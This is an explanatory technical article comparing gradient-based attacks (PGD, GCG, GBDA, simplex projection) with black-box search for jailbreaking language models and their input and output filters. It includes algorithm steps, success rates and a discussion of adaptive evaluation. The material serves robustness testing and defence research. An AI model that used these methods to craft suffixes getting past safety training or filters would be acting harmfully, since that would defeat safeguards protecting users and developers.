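# Why gradient-based attacks struggle on text prompts and multi-stage defences, and when black-box search is preferred

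## What a gradient-based attack is, and the argument against using one on text

An adversarial input is one built deliberately to make a machine-learning model fail. The failure might be a wrong label on a photograph, a junk email that reaches the inbox, or a chatbot's answer to a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers look for such inputs, and testers try to find them first. Trying inputs at random is slow, so both need a guide to which change to try next. For neural networks, they have mostly used the gradient of a loss. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards body NIST (2025) traces this method to 2013, when two research groups independently used it to find adversarial inputs. The method works extremely well on images, but many researchers argue that it works badly on text, especially against language models that sit behind filters, and that a tester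 does better with a search that only tries inputs and compares scores.

### Losses, gradients and access

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a stated goal. An attacker wants a high loss on the correct label when targeting an image classifier, and a low loss on a reply that complies when targeting a chatbot. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a vector that gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss changes when that number alone changes slightly. A gradient-based attack uses this vector to choose a change to the input, makes the change, and repeats.

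Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. With the weights, an attacker can run backpropagation, the same algorithm that trains the network, and obtain every entry of the gradient at once with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, so much depends on what the system returns. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the system returns its confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the final label. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides access to language models into full weights, outputs with probabilities, and generated text alone.

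An evaluator who sees next-token probabilities can often compute a loss, though not its gradient, and so can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. An evaluator who sees only text has to get a score another way, for instance by having a second model grade the replies.

### Why gradients became the standard on images

The usual attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and the standard reference for it is Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker starts at or near the original image $x$ and repeats one update:

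$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount. $S$ is the set of changes the test allows, and $\Pi$ brings the image back within that set whenever a step leaves it. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how attack research has changed since the image era, gives a typical limit of 8/255 of each pixel's range, a change that a person will hardly notice.

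Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. Close to $x$ the loss is almost linear, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the best choice is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$, which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so even tiny increases from each one can add up to a large increase in the loss. The approximation holds only near $x$, so PGD takes a short step and then computes a new gradient.

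The search isn't guaranteed to find a strong attack, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the runs ended at different peaks of very similar height, usually after a small number of steps. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that some isolated higher peak might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. PGD takes little compute, needs no human ingenuity, and did better than people could against image defences.

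### What changes when the input is text

A tokeniser first cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list that often has between 32,000 and 200,000 entries. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, which is as long as the list and holds a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by a learned matrix picks out the token's embedding, typically a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From there on, the model does the same kind of smooth arithmetic as an image classifier.

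The model's loss has a gradient with respect to a word's embedding, though not with respect to the word itself. PGD would add a small vector to that embedding, but the sum is almost never the embedding of any token, so nobody could type it. The tester has to replace one whole token with another, and the embeddings of two tokens can lie far apart.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework that gathers these attacks in one place, write the task as a search for the string $t$ that minimises

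$$\sum_{i} L\left(M(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\right)$$

where $M$ is the model, $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the fixed text before and after the string, $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, and $y_i$ is the output that the attacker wants for input $i$. With 32,000 tokens to choose from and a string of 20 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ candidates. Changing only one of the 20 still leaves 640,000 options at every step. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the attack that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced, uses the gradient to shortlist some of those options and then tests them by running the model.

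Many deployed systems also use more than one model. In a common arrangement, an input filter, usually a small neural network, classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt passes, the main model writes a reply, and an output filter classifies that reply. If either filter flags a problem, the user gets a stock refusal. A prompt defeats such a pipeline only if the input filter passes it, the main model produces the unwanted behaviour, and the output filter passes the reply. NIST describes such filters as defence in depth, but warns that they can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

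### Success rates, and the trouble with weak attacks

Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted requests on which the attack obtained the unwanted behaviour. A judge decides what counts as success, and can be a person, a simple rule such as a search for words of refusal, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that papers compute the rate too differently for their results to be compared. Suppose that each sampled reply to a prompt has a 5% chance of being harmful. One try per prompt gives a success rate of 5%, while fifty independent tries, counted as a success if any of them works, give 92%. A claim that one search method beats another is therefore weak unless both had the same number of tries and the same judge.

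A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack was poor rather than that the defence is strong, and researchers testing image defences have often mistaken a poor attack for a strong defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven seemed strong because they spoiled the gradients that the usual attack relies on. Adversarial images still existed, but that attack could no longer find them. Attacks designed for these defences broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

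An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or tunes with knowledge of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why defences need to be tested this way: existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences, and may fail against a new one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them adaptively. Nasr and colleagues found something similar with language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve recent defences, the majority of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Whether a safety claim is meaningful therefore depends on the search method used to test it.

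### The argument for black-box search

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) made an early form of the argument in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. They observed that image attacks depend on continuous inputs and unnoticeable changes, whereas words are discrete and readers notice when one is changed. So they used a genetic algorithm, a black-box search that keeps a population of candidates, recombines the best and alters them at random. By swapping words for near-synonyms, it fooled a small classifier of film reviews on 97% of attempts, and a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another on 70%. A greedy version of the same word swaps managed 52% on the reviews. The paper shows that black-box search can work on text, but not whether it works better than a gradient attack, because it didn't test one.

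For today's language models and the filters around them, the argument runs as follows.

1. Gradients predict the effect of token changes poorly. A gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one.
2. Chained modules remove or distort gradients. A filter that returns only "pass" or "block" gives no slope to follow, the main model hands its output filter a string of discrete tokens, and a module behind a commercial interface exposes no gradient at all.
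3. A prompt that must satisfy several modules faces conflicting objectives. A change that makes the main model more likely to comply can also make the input filter more likely to object.
4. Black-box search needs only scores. It runs in the same way whether or not anything in the pipeline is differentiable.

Therefore black-box search is preferable.

Each premise has some support. For the first, *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) measured only a marginal improvement from using token gradients over picking tokens at random. Rando and colleagues likewise call discrete optimisation of prompts "close to random search".

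Attacks on multimodal models also suggest that text is harder to attack than images. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the text attacks available at the time failed even where brute force found an adversarial prompt, while small changes to an image easily made models that accept both images and text misbehave. The text result is dated, since GCG appeared a month later, but the contrast with images is still informative. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) reports the same ordering, with audio, which is continuous, about as easy to attack as images. That comparison is weaker evidence because the text attack substituted words while the audio attack used PGD, so the method changed along with the medium.

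The second premise draws on the image defences of 2018. Athalye and colleagues described three ways such defences disrupt gradients. The gradients can be missing or wrong, randomness can make them unreliable, or they can vanish or explode over a long chain of computations. GCG illustrates the third premise. Its strings tend to be gibberish, and *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) notes that a filter for improbable text easily detects them. For the fourth, *GenAttack* (2018) used a genetic algorithm on images and got past defences that manipulate gradients, without computing or estimating any gradients.

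The conclusion that black-box search is preferable follows less directly than the list suggests. White-box access includes everything that black-box access offers, so an evaluator who holds the weights can always ignore the gradient and search by score. Score-based search is therefore preferable only if it finds more successful attacks for the same effort, which experiments would have to show. Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign that the defence is masking its gradients, and they responded by repairing the gradients and attacking again.

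The third premise also applies to black-box search. If two filters and a model impose conflicting requirements on a prompt, a genetic algorithm has to reconcile them in its fitness score, just as a gradient attack has to in its loss. GCG is partly a gradient attack and partly a search, since it uses the gradient only to suggest candidate prompts and chooses among them by running the model.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

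Critics of these attacks often say that gradients "do not transfer", which can mean either of two things. Alzantot and colleagues meant that a method that works on pixels "obviously does not transfer to the natural language domain". This is roughly the first premise, and one can test it on a single model if its weights are available.

The other meaning of "does not transfer" is that a finished prompt worked on a surrogate model but failed on the target. An evaluator who lacks the target's weights can run a gradient attack on a surrogate whose weights are available, then submit the resulting prompt to the target. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a transfer attack, as opposed to a direct attack, which is built on the model under test.

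The two failures are independent. A gradient attack may work on text, quickly finding a prompt that succeeds against an open model, and that prompt may still do nothing to a commercial system. A prompt that a genetic algorithm evolved on one model can also fail on another, so the second failure isn't specific to gradients. The argument against using a surrogate's gradients in that case is that a black-box search could have queried the real target from the start.

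## What the gradient says about replacing one token

The case for black-box search starts from the premise that gradients poorly predict the effect of changing a token. Because replacing a token is a single, well-defined operation, one can derive mathematically when the prediction holds, and researchers have measured its accuracy in real models.

### The linear estimate and its error

Fix every token of a prompt except one. The loss is then a function $f$ of one embedding. Let $x$ be the embedding of the current token and $x+d$ the embedding of a candidate replacement, so that $d$ is the jump between them. Taylor's theorem gives

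$$f(x+d) = f(x) + d\cdot\nabla f(x) + R(d)$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient at the current token and $R(d)$ is a remainder. For short jumps the remainder is about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{\top}Hd$, with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, so it grows with the square of the distance. A gradient-based attack drops $R(d)$ and takes $d\cdot\nabla f(x)$ as the change in the loss. The true change is

$$f(x+d)-f(x)=\int_0^1 d\cdot\nabla f(x+td)\,dt$$

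which averages the slope along the straight line from the old embedding to the new one. The linear estimate uses the slope at the start of the line for the whole of it.

The estimate is popular because it takes little compute. Every candidate at a given position starts from the same $x$, so the ranking depends only on the dot product of each candidate's embedding with the gradient. One backward pass and one matrix multiplication score the entire vocabulary. Wang and colleagues prove that the token GCG ranks first is the best replacement under the linear approximation of the loss. The ranking is guaranteed to hold for the real loss only if the loss is linear over the whole of every jump. Where the loss curves, the ranking still holds only if the remainders are too small, or too similar, to change it.

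PGD on images is optimal in the same sense, but over far shorter jumps.

A one-dimensional example shows how much that matters. Let the loss be $f(x) = 1 - x + x^2/2$, with the current token at 0, where the loss is 1. The slope there is −1, so the estimated loss at any point $d$ is $1-d$.

| Point | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.5 |

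If the vocabulary offers tokens at 1 and 3, the gradient ranks 3 first. Moving there raises the loss from 1 to 2.5, while moving to 1 would have halved it. The gradient's estimate of the loss is off by 0.5 at the nearer token and by 4.5 at the farther one, an error nine times as large at three times the distance. An image attack on the same function could step to 0.1, where the estimate is almost exact, compute a new slope, and repeat until it reached the minimum at 1. A text attack can't do this because there is no token at 0.1.

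Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the direction of a jump matters as well as its length. The dot product is the length of the jump times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a candidate can therefore rank highly because it is far away, even if it is poorly aligned with the downhill direction. If one candidate is one unit away with a cosine of 0.9, and another is four units away with a cosine of 0.3, their scores are 0.9 and 1.2 times the gradient's length. The second candidate ranks higher, although the linear estimate is less reliable at that distance.

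### GCG: shortlist first, then test

GCG doesn't use this ranking alone to make the final choice. It starts with a request followed by an adversarial suffix, which was 20 tokens long in the original experiments, and a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one step works as follows.

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt. This gives an estimate for each of the 640,000 possible single-token replacements.
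2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss, which leaves 5,120 replacements.
3. Draw 512 of these at random, run the model on each resulting prompt, and compute its exact loss.
4. Keep the prompt with the lowest exact loss and start again from it.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* originally set a budget of 500 steps, which requires 500 gradients and 256,000 exact evaluations. In the fourth step, GCG chooses greedily, taking the best of the current candidates and never backtracking. The published version takes that candidate even if all 512 are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

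In the one-dimensional example, GCG would test both tokens and keep the one at 1. A bad estimate harms the search only when it leaves good tokens off the shortlist or lets in so many poor ones that a random draw rarely finds anything better. The shortlist holds 0.8% of the vocabulary at each position, so this could easily happen.

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that processed news articles character by character. They wrote the replacement of character $a$ with character $b$ as a vector with −1 in one place and 1 in another, and estimated its effect as the difference between two entries of the gradient. This took one forward and one backward pass, instead of a separate run of the classifier for every possible swap. Using these estimates to guide a search over sequences of edits, they fooled the classifier, at a confidence of 0.9, on more than 90% of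 articles. A black-box attack that made random character changes did much worse. This was an early case of gradients working well on discrete text, though an alphabet is far smaller than a modern vocabulary. When they swapped whole words instead, under strict rules to preserve the meaning, they found adversarial versions of only 2% of the test sentences.

*AutoPrompt* (2020) introduced the shortlist. To find prompts that draw out what a language model has learned, it ranked tokens by the dot product of their embeddings with the gradient and kept the top $k$ as candidates. GCG differs only in that it spreads its tests over all positions, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there.

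That small change made the attack succeed far more often. With the same shortlist size and the same 512 evaluations per step, GCG made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, released by Meta the same year, the figures were 57% and 3%. Both methods used the same kind of gradient, so the gain came from how GCG used its exact evaluations.

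### How well the gradient ranks tokens

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens. They took 20 requests from AdvBench, the set of harmful requests released with GCG, and chose four random positions in the suffix for each. At each chosen position they tried every token in the vocabulary, 32,000 for three of their models and 128,256 for Llama-3, and recorded the exact loss. This took about 2.6 million evaluations for each of the three models and over 10 million for Llama-3. They then compared the true ranking with the gradient's ranking and with a random one.

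Their yardstick was rank-biased overlap. For each depth $k$ it takes the share of tokens that two rankings have in common among their top $k$, and averages these shares with weights that fall as $k$ grows:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k\ge 1} p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|S_k\cap T_k|}{k}$$

$S_k$ and $T_k$ are the top $k$ tokens of the two rankings, and $p$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. Identical rankings score 1. The gradient's ranking scored 0.517 on Llama-3, 0.506 on Llama-2, 0.503 on Mistral and 0.507 on Vicuna, while random order scored about 0.50 on all four. Wang and colleagues cite scores typically above 0.90 for image models. They conclude from these scores that the gradient is marginally better than random choice.

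This is strong evidence against the linear approximation. Across the whole vocabulary, the gradient at the current token gives almost no information about which replacements would lower the loss. However, GCG only needs a shortlist that contains more useful tokens than a random draw would, not a good ranking of the whole vocabulary. Rank-biased overlap, as used here, can barely detect such a shortlist.

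Random order scores one half, so the measure must weight all depths about equally, down to the bottom of the vocabulary. Two random orderings of $N$ tokens share, on average, a fraction $k/N$ of their top $k$. This fraction is close to 0 when $k$ is much smaller than $N$, so a measure that gave most of its weight to the top would score random order close to 0.

With equal weights, a ranking that put the 256 best of 32,000 tokens in the right order and shuffled the rest would score only about 0.535. With Llama-3's larger vocabulary, the same ranking would score about 0.511, less than the real gradient's 0.517. A shortlist containing a tenth of the 256 best tokens would hold twelve times as many of them as a random one, but on a vocabulary of 32,000 it would raise the score only from 0.500 to about 0.503. The measured scores are therefore consistent with either a useless shortlist or a rather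 good one.

*ADAPT* (2026) studies feature visualisation, the search for text that strongly activates an internal feature of a model. It records the gradient rank of each token replacement that improved the objective. Among the candidates GCG proposed, the improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranks. GCG proposes only shortlisted tokens, so the order within the shortlist evidently matters little.

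*ADAPT* then drew candidates without gradients, from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Those with the best gradient ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the improvements, so on this evidence the shortlist is better than chance. But it also misses many useful tokens, because many improvements came from the middle of the ranking and the gradient systematically undervalued some tokens that lowered the loss.

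### GCG against random replacement

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether such a shortlist helps, by comparing GCG with a random method. Like GCG, the random method keeps the candidate with the lowest exact loss, but it chooses its candidate tokens at random. They also ran AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from jailbreak prompts written by people, and their own method, functional homotopy. They tried each method on 200 requests, half from AdvBench and half from the similar HarmBench set, and a fine-tuned language model judged the replies. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

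| Model and number of steps | GCG | Random replacement | AutoDAN | Functional homotopy with random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 500 steps | 53.5 | 28.0 | 53.5 | 86.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, 1,000 steps | 63.5 | 37.5 | 61.5 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3 8B, 500 steps | 44.5 | 33.5 | 17.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, 1,000 steps | 59.0 | 47.0 | 19.5 | 76.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 500 steps | 99.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
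| Vicuna 7B, 500 steps | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but they are still useful for comparing methods. Every method works on Mistral and Vicuna, so the differences show up only on the two Llama models. On those, GCG beats random replacement at the same number of steps by 11 to 26 percentage points, so its shortlist must be better than chance. The overlap score doesn't predict how well an attack will work. It was practically the same on Vicuna and Llama-2, while GCG's success rate after 500 steps was 99.5% on Vicuna and 53.5% on Llama-2.

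Wang and colleagues object that a GCG step takes 85% more time than a random one, because of the backward pass, and suggest that extra random steps may do better in the same time. Their own table shows roughly a tie on Llama-3 and a clear lead for GCG on Llama-2. By their reckoning, 500 GCG steps take as long as about 900 random steps, so it is roughly fair to compare GCG at 500 steps with random replacement at 1,000. On Llama-3, GCG scores 44.5% and random replacement 47.0%, a difference of five requests out of 200, which chance could easily produce. On Llama-2, GCG scores 53.5% and random replacement 37.5%, a difference of 32 requests, even though random replacement had slightly more time. Small gaps deserve little weight anyway, because an appendix to the same paper lists GCG at 69.5% on Llama-2 after 1,000 steps, while the main table lists 63.5%.

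The homotopy results give random replacement better support. Functional homotopy relies on a model's weights being continuous, unlike its input. It first fine-tunes the model by gradient descent until the model complies easily, saving copies along the way. It then attacks the most compliant copy, which is easy, and uses the resulting suffix as the starting point for attacking a slightly stricter copy. It repeats this step back to the original model, so that each attack is only a little harder than the one before.

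With this schedule, random replacement reached 99.5% on Llama-2 and 76.5% on Llama-3, while GCG reached 99.0% and 77.5%. Once the search had a good starting point at every stage, the gradient shortlist took time without improving the results. This isn't evidence for black-box search, however, because the method fine-tunes the target, which requires access to its weights and uses gradients with respect to them instead of the input.

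Wang and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every instance unless P = NP. They show that a small neural network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each condition lists three true-or-false statements, at least one of which must hold. The network has one input per variable, a hidden unit for each condition that outputs 1 when the condition holds, and an output equal to minus the number of conditions met. With $k$ conditions, an input that brings the output down to $-k$ solves the puzzle. A method that could always find the best input to an arbitrary network could therefore solve 3-SAT. The proof concerns the worst case and applies equally to genetic algorithms and GCG, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

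### Correcting the gradient

If the token gradient is a poor guide, one response is to improve it rather than discard it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, start from the observation that with an exact gradient, the top-ranked token would always be the best one, so GCG could test only that token at each step. GCG tests 512 candidates per step because the gradient estimate is so far off.

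Li and colleagues traced part of the error to the structure of the network. Each block of a language model computes something from its input and adds the result to an unchanged copy of that input, so the gradient flows back through both the computation and the copy. They found that in most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat these two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions and weakened each other. When they swapped in activations from an altered prompt, the copy route affected the loss much more than the computation route did.

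So they halved the part of the gradient that came through the computation. The result is no longer a true gradient, but it raised GCG's success rate on 100 AdvBench requests from 38% to 62%. When they weakened the other part instead, the success rate fell to 0%. They also tried replacing the gradient at one point inside the network with the direction in which the attack had already moved the model's internal state. Combining this with the first change raised the success rate to 68%.

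These runs shortlisted only four tokens per position and made only 20 exact evaluations per step, so the quality of the ranking mattered more than in ordinary GCG. They took about three minutes per suffix, while GCG with its original 512 evaluations took 85 minutes and reached 44% success. The two corrections together also raised success on three other models, from 33% to 52% on Llama-2-13B, from 74% to 93% on a Mistral model and from 59% to 68% on Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini.

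The fall to 0% bears on the dispute over random choice. That version of the attack made as many exact evaluations as the others and differed only in which tokens it proposed. If proposals hardly mattered, it should have done about as well. A spoiled gradient may be worse than random choice, so this isn't quite the missing comparison, but it does show that at small budgets the shortlist can determine whether an attack succeeds.

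When Li and colleagues used GCG to find one suffix for many requests and repeated the search ten times on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate on AdvBench ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%. A single run of such an attack therefore gives very little evidence of how well the method works compared with others.

### Predicting the gradient

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass. Once the regression is fitted, the attack needs no backward pass. The rest of GCG stays the same, including the shortlist and the choice from it by exact loss.

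The tests covered Llama-2-7B and two more recent Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025). The table shows success rates in percent on the HarmBench and JailbreakBench request sets.

| Model and request set | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0 | 21.0 |
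| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The predicted gradient performed as well as the exact one, within the margin of error. Where the attack worked usefully well, the predicted gradient produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. The search was small, with ten-token suffixes, 25 steps and a shortlist of 64 tokens per position.

The prediction is not especially accurate. In a separate experiment, Ciosek and colleagues used the same technique to attack the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B directly, moving them by tiny amounts whether or not the result matched a token. In their accuracy checks, the cosine similarity between predicted and exact gradients was between 0.33 and 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For this type of attack, the inaccuracy reduced the success rate of ten-step PGD on HarmBench from 72.1% with exact gradients to 18.7% with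 predicted ones.

Mathematically, an approximate gradient should harm PGD more than GCG. PGD relies on the gradient at every step, and its steps are short enough for an exact gradient to be very accurate, so the errors in an approximate one accumulate. GCG makes jumps so long that even the exact gradient predicts their effect only roughly. It then evaluates the candidates exactly, which catches most of the gradient's mistakes, so switching to an approximate gradient does little harm.

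The experiment doesn't show whether random proposals would have done just as well, because its random baseline was a completely random suffix with no search. That baseline succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B. Ciosek and colleagues say it is not a version of GCG with random candidates, since it makes no use of exact losses. The comparison between GCG and random replacement on the two Llama models is still the more relevant evidence.

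The regression has to be trained on exact gradients, 16,640 examples for HarmBench, and the evaluator has to refit it for each model, objective and type of request. The speedup is therefore worthwhile only for someone who plans to run a great many attacks.

How much time an attack saves by skipping the gradient depends on how much of its running time the gradient takes up. The speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times in attempts per second implies that the backward pass took between a third and two thirds of the running time, which is consistent with the 85% increase in running time that Wang and colleagues measured. The share was smaller in the runs by Li and colleagues. Cutting the exact evaluations from 512 to 20 per step shortened those runs almost in proportion, from 85 minutes to 3, so the gradient can't have taken up much of the 85 minutes. When the gradient takes so little time, it is fair to compare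 GCG with random replacement at equal numbers of steps, and GCG does better in that comparison on both Llama models.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the estimate might get worse as models grow. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it does. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the replies. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded 62.6% of the time against Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% against Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% against GPT-OSS-20B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). They attribute the decline to the more complex loss landscapes of larger models, where a greedy search gets stuck more easily.

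One variant of GCG tries to keep the search from getting stuck by sampling tokens in proportion to how promising their gradients look and sometimes accepting a worse suffix. On Llama-3.2-1B, 73.6% of replies contained no words of refusal, compared with 68.7% for plain GCG, but the variant did no better when GPT-4o judged the replies.

Model size is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The three models come from different developers, who trained them in different ways and at different times to refuse harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, which may make a fixed opening phrase a less suitable target. The budget was 20,000 evaluations (200 steps of 100), about 8% of the original budget, and an attack that needs more evaluations on a harder target will look weak if it stops that early. The kind of request also mattered. On a set of coding requests,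 the attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 12.3% of the time.

Attack success varies widely between models of similar size. After 500 steps, GCG succeeded on 99.5% of requests against Vicuna and 53.5% against Llama-2, though both have 7 billion parameters. Ciosek and colleagues found that HarmBench success fell from 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, which is only slightly larger but a generation newer. Size made little difference within the Llama-2 family, where Li and colleagues ran GCG with its original settings and got 44% with 7 billion parameters and 40% with 13 billion. That is a narrow range of sizes, but it gives no sign that the gradient shortlist fails as models grow. The sharp drops between other models may be due more to better safety training than to size.

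## Optimising in continuous space and rounding back to tokens

An attacker can use a continuous relaxation, in which each position in the suffix holds a weighted mixture of tokens. The attacker adjusts the weights in short steps by gradient descent, whereas GCG swaps one token for another. At the end, the attacker converts each mixture into a real token.

### Mixtures and the rounding gap

For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the weights at one position form a point in the probability simplex:

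$$\Delta = \Big\{ w \in \mathbb{R}^{V} : w_j \ge 0,\ \sum_{j} w_j = 1 \Big\}$$

With three tokens the simplex is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one token, and every other point is a mixture. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, $e(w) = \sum_j w_j e_j$. The gradient of its loss $f$ with respect to the weights has entries $e_j \cdot \nabla f$, the same dot products that GCG uses to rank replacements. A relaxation instead uses them to move the weights at all positions a little, which keeps the linear estimate accurate, and then computes a new gradient.

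To get back to text, the attacker must replace each mixture with a single token, usually the one with the largest weight. The resulting rise in loss is the rounding gap. Suppose the loss is $x^2$ and the only tokens lie at −1 and +1. A weight of $p$ on the token at +1 puts the input at $x = 2p-1$, so the loss is $(2p-1)^2$. Gradient descent finds the minimum at $p = \tfrac12$, where the loss is 0. Either token alone has a loss of 1, so the gap is 1, and the equal weights give no basis for choosing between the tokens.

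### Sampling with Gumbel-softmax

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, treated the weights as probabilities and tried to minimise the average loss of token strings drawn from them. In the example, every draw gives −1 or +1, so the average loss is 1 whatever the weights, and the false minimum disappears. In general, if the weights at all other positions stay fixed, the average loss is linear in the weights at one position, so putting all the weight there on some single token is at least as good as any mixture.

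A random draw has no gradient, however, so Guo and colleagues approximated it with the Gumbel-softmax formula:

$$\tilde w_j = \frac{\exp\left((\theta_j + g_j)/T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\theta_v + g_v)/T\right)}$$

Here the $\theta_j$ are adjustable scores, the $g_j$ are random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. When $T$ is near 0, almost all the weight falls on one token, and each token is chosen with the probability the scores assign it. At a high temperature the weights even out, and the rounding gap returns. If the temperature is very low, though, the weights hardly respond to small changes in the scores, so the gradient is of little use.

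The method, GBDA, worked well on the text classifiers of the time. It cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, while BERT-Attack, a black-box word-replacement method, cut it to 10.6%. Both took around 20 seconds per text. Guo and colleagues could also add penalties to the loss for odd phrasing and changed meaning, because both penalties are differentiable.

GBDA did much worse against chat models. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) called it "virtually unable to fool aligned LLMs", although it scored 40% on Vicuna in their own results. The task was probably harder, because the classifier attack started close to an existing text and only had to change one label, whereas a chat attack has to build from scratch a suffix that makes a whole phrase likely.

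### Projecting onto the simplex

Geisler and colleagues dropped the random sampling and adapted PGD, the standard image attack. A gradient step usually leaves weights that no longer sum to 1, so PGD moves them to the nearest point of the simplex by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative result to zero. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0. This projection sets many weights to exactly zero, which a softmax never does. In one run on a model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, it left around ten candidates per position.

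A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight may be spread. It measures evenness with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j w_j^2$, which is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even mixture of many. In the example with tokens at −1 and +1, a limit of 0.18 forces the weights to be at least as uneven as 0.9 and 0.1. The lowest loss within the limit is then 0.64, and the rounding gap shrinks from 1 to 0.36. The limit keeps the search away from mixtures that are far from every real token, but it doesn't lower the loss at either token.

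Like GCG, PGD chooses its final suffix by exact loss. It rounds the whole suffix to tokens at every step, evaluates the result and keeps the best string so far.

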